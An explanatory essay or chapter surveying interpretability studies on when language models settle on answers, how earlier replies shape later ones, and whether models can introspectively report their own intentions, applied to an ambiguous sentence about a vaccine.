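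Interventions, however, can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. In that case, they show what some activity can do, but not that it normally occurs.

### When an answer becomes settled

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how long a model has settled on an answer before stating it. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to do the addition on the first three lines, write "even" or "odd" on the fourth, and give a verdict of "yes" or "no" on the fifth and last.

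After every token, the researchers calculated how probable the model would make each verdict if the verdict came next. If *P<sub>t</sub>* is that probability after *t* tokens, the model's preference is

δ<sub>*t*</sub> = log *P<sub>t</sub>*(yes) − log *P<sub>t</sub>*(no).

A value of 0 is a tie, and a value of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability that the two verdicts share. The model counts as committed from the first token at which three conditions hold:

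- It favours the verdict that it will eventually give.
- δ<sub>*t*</sub> is at least 2 or at most −2.
- The favoured verdict doesn't change again before the model states it.

"Commitment" here means a settled preference between two ways of continuing a text, which is much weaker than being answerable for a claim. The lead is the number of tokens between the point of commitment and the verdict.

Letting the model finish its answer from each point would not have shown how strongly it favored that answer, because the researchers had set it to always choose the most probable next token. It would have written the same ending every time, even if other tokens had been nearly as probable.

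| Task | Conversations | Average position of the verdict | Average lead | Average lead in a stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | Token 43 | 17.4 tokens | 3.5 tokens |
| The same, with a reworded prompt | 96 | Token 54 | 19.7 tokens | 4.7 tokens |
| The same, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 96 | Token 41 | 17.2 tokens | 4.2 tokens |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 64 | Token 37 | 31.1 tokens | 13.7 tokens |

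The rerun used templates that held the model's output more strictly to the required format. The leads were positive in both versions, but their length evidently depends on the template.

The short leads in the first three tasks are weak evidence of a hidden decision, because anyone who has read "even" on the fourth line also knows the verdict, which the model writes about a few tokens later. The last task is more suggestive. In the main run, the model's verdict was settled after about five tokens on average, before it could have written out much of the arithmetic. In eight conversations, the model settled on a wrong verdict an average of 18.6 tokens before giving it, so the measure tracks what the model is going to write, whether or not it is true.

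A strong preference partway through did not always last. In the basic even-or-odd task, the favoured verdict changed about four times per conversation. Zhang and colleagues tried treating the model as committed as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and the same verdict had led for three tokens. This rule predicted the final verdict only 52% of the time, little better than chance. A researcher who checked only once for a preferred reading of the vaccine sentence, while the model was still writing, could also mistake a temporary preference for the final one.

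The researchers also tried to push the model towards one verdict by changing its activations. δ was typically about 2.6 away from a tie, and their strongest push moved it by an average of 0.115. None of the model's written verdicts changed. The preference they had measured predicted the answer, but they did not find activity that controlled it.

### How one answer changes the next

Models often stay consistent with their earlier replies. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) looked for the activity inside the model that causes this. The study used 120 topics, including sports, foods, animals and professions, with six yes-or-no questions about each. One pair was "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Asking every pair in both orders gave 30 combinations per topic, or 3,600 in all.

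Armstrong wrote the first answer into the model's side of the conversation, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the model's answers to the second question. The two conversations differed by a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the results. If ℓ is the log-odds of "yes" to the second question, log(*P*(yes)/*P*(no)), the effect of the first answer is

κ = ℓ(after "Yes") − ℓ(after "No").

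For example, if the model gives "yes" a 73% chance after "Yes" and a 50% chance after "No", κ is about 1 − 0 = 1.

A negative κ is not necessarily a fault, because a model that has called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, answering "Yes" to the first question made "yes" to the second more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. Earlier answers therefore influenced later ones, but not simply by making the model repeat itself.

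To find the direction behind this effect, Armstrong subtracted the activations after "No" from those after "Yes" for each question. The effect of one answer on another tended to be more positive when the two questions' directions were more alike (rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85, depending on the model). Armstrong then averaged the directions over questions to get one shared direction per model, and removed it.

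| Model | Average change in the chance of "yes" | Pairs in which "Yes" made a second "yes" likelier | Effect left without the shared direction | Effect left without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% | 6% | 102% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% | 3% | 106% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 points | 19% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6 points | 36% | 10% | 101% |
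| Gemma-2-9B | 6 points | 56% | 3% | 101% |

Removing the shared direction left at most 17% of the effect in all 22 models. This is much stronger evidence of causation than Zhang and colleagues got from their pushes. The removal did not reduce the effect by disabling the models. When Armstrong exempted the first token of each conversation from the removal, 18 of the 19 instruction-trained models became at most 1.3% worse at predicting ordinary text, by a standard measure.

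Models differed in how they used the direction. In the smallest instruction-trained models, the ten most important attention heads accounted for the whole effect, but in the models with 70 billion parameters or more they accounted for only 28% to 40%. Results also depended on the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 became more likely to say a second "yes" in 12% of pairs when instructed to answer as a survey respondent, and in 81% when instructed to be a helpful assistant. Someone who had learned how this model's earlier answers affect its later ones under one prompt would often have predicted the wrong effect under the other.

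It is less clear that the direction represents commitment. Because it comes from subtracting "No" from "Yes", it may partly represent a general leaning towards "yes". Removing it also changed answers to questions Armstrong asked on their own, with no earlier answer to be consistent with. Even when Armstrong did not remove it at the first token, only 66% of Qwen3-4B's answers to those questions and 60% of Qwen3-1.7B's stayed the same.

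The models were also influenced by first answers that someone else had written, like the people who argued for opinions that a trick questionnaire had attributed to them. If a similar direction exists for replies such as "I meant safer than the old vaccine", it could affect the model's later answers whether or not the reply correctly reported what the model had meant.

### A word planted in the reply

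In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model's answer to "Did you mean that?" depends on its earlier activity. Anthropic, which developed the models, announced the research in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

In one experiment, a Claude model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind. The researcher fills in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asks whether the model meant to say it or said it by accident. The model usually answers that it was an accident.

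Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the model's activations changed. Lindsey computed a direction for the concept of bread by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average activations for other words. Adding this direction while the model processed the sentence made the model more likely to accept "bread" as its own choice. The model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case, it identified its reason as bizarre and took back the claim.

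In one control, adding the direction for a different word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to interference. In another, adding the bread direction later, while the model read the question about its intention, didn't have the effect either, so the concept had to be active before the word appeared.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 combinations of sentence and word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, and weaker but present in many of the others. In Opus 4.1, it occurred only when Lindsey changed the activity in a limited range of layers, and it peaked slightly more than halfway through the model. The comparison between models used the layer and strength that worked best for each, so it shows how large the effect can be but doesn't measure how often a model would normally use such activity.

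Lindsey counts a reply as introspective only if it is accurate, depends causally on the internal state it describes, and is not something the model could have inferred by reading its own output. The model must also represent the state internally as a state, such as "a thought about bread" rather than just "bread", though Lindsey did not show this directly. A reply such as "I meant safer than the old vaccine" could be accurate and still fail the causal condition, for example if the model interprets every sentence of this form that way.

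The planted-word experiment is evidence that a model's reply about what it intended can depend on activity from before the answer. Lindsey suggests that the model compares the word with what it had been about to say. But if the model considers the sentence afresh when asked, adding "bread" to the activations for that sentence might also make bread seem a natural association. Lindsey treats consulting a stored intention and working out the answer again as two ends of a range.

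The experiment also shows how such a reply can go wrong. The model claimed to have meant a word that the researcher had chosen, because the model's internal activity matched that word. From a check of this kind, the parent could learn that the model was likely to write the vaccine sentence, but not which comparison the sentence made.

### Recognising its own text

A model might also deny writing a planted reply because it seems out of character. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when a model rejects a political opinion someone has put into its reply, it may only be reasoning about what a model like itself would say. Planting a random word like "bread" instead reduces this problem because the word expresses no opinion.

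Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a subtler sign that models recognize their own replies. They measured how widely a model spread its probability over possible next tokens as it processed a reply. Each of five large models was more certain of what came next in its own replies than in those of the other four. The difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in the version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Given open-ended prompts, trained models had also largely settled on a topic before writing their first word. They became less certain when the researchers began the reply with a different topic.

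When asked, models could also tell that someone else had supplied their reply, but they did so by a different mechanism, which became active only just before they gave their judgment. A model that correctly reports that it didn't write something may therefore work this out only because somebody asks. Similarly, when a model is asked which vaccine it meant, its reply could draw on earlier activity and still be a conclusion it hadn't reached before the question.

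### What a model can report about its activity

To report a reading, a model would have to identify what its earlier activity represented, not just notice whether a word fitted it. In another test, Lindsey added a concept to the model's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, and it never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

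Other researchers found similar detection in openly available models but disagree about what it involves. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts in a Qwen and a Llama model. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, often "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines whether the models represent their own states or only react to something irregular. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would be of little use to the parent, because neither comparison with the vaccine is unusual.

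A model's replies may also understate what is in its activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but these signs weakened before the output. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the directions involved in refusing requests improved detection by about 50%. A model's denial that it had any particular comparison in mind could therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

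Some activity inside a model has almost no effect on what it writes. Lindsey asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Opus 4.1 represented the word in its later layers, but the representation had faded to its normal level by the final layer. A model could likewise represent a reading of its own sentence that had little influence on what it wrote, and it would be odd to call that reading what the sentence meant.

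### Looking for a reading

None of these studies tracks which reading of an ambiguous sentence was active when a model wrote it. They concern verdicts, yes-or-no answers, single words and topics, which all visibly change the text, whereas two readings of the vaccine sentence share every word. The work on BERT comes closer, since it found that the vectors for an ambiguous word clustered by sense, but it concerns how a model represents a word in text it is given rather than text it writes.

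A researcher could adapt these methods to the vaccine sentence. She would first write many conversations that end with it. In half of them, the parent has asked about replacing the old vaccine, and in the other half, the parent has asked how children's reactions compare with adults'. Subtracting one half's average activations at the end of the sentence from the other's would give a direction for the comparison. This direction might only represent the word "replace" or "adults", so she would need to test it on conversations with different wording. She could then measure it in conversations that leave the comparison open, ask the follow-up question, and ask again after removing the direction from the activations for the sentence.

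| Does the direction predict the reply? | Does removing it change the reply? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reply draws on activity from when the model wrote the sentence, so it could be a report |
| Yes | No | The activity accompanies a reading, but the reply comes from something else |
| No | Yes | Removing the direction disrupts something else that the reply needs |
| No | No | The model chooses a reading when asked, or the direction doesn't represent readings |

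She would have to compare different conversations, because copies of the same conversation have the same activations up to the follow-up question, apart from tiny rounding differences. In the earlier example, where twenty copies split eleven to nine, activity during the vaccine sentence could explain why the split was so even. It could not explain why a particular copy gave one reply rather than the other, because that depended on the random choice of words in the reply, after the question.

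For the same reason, the researcher can take her measurements months after the parent read the sentence, as long as someone has kept the model and the full text of the conversation, including any written reasoning. She runs the text through the model again and measures the activity behind the sentence.
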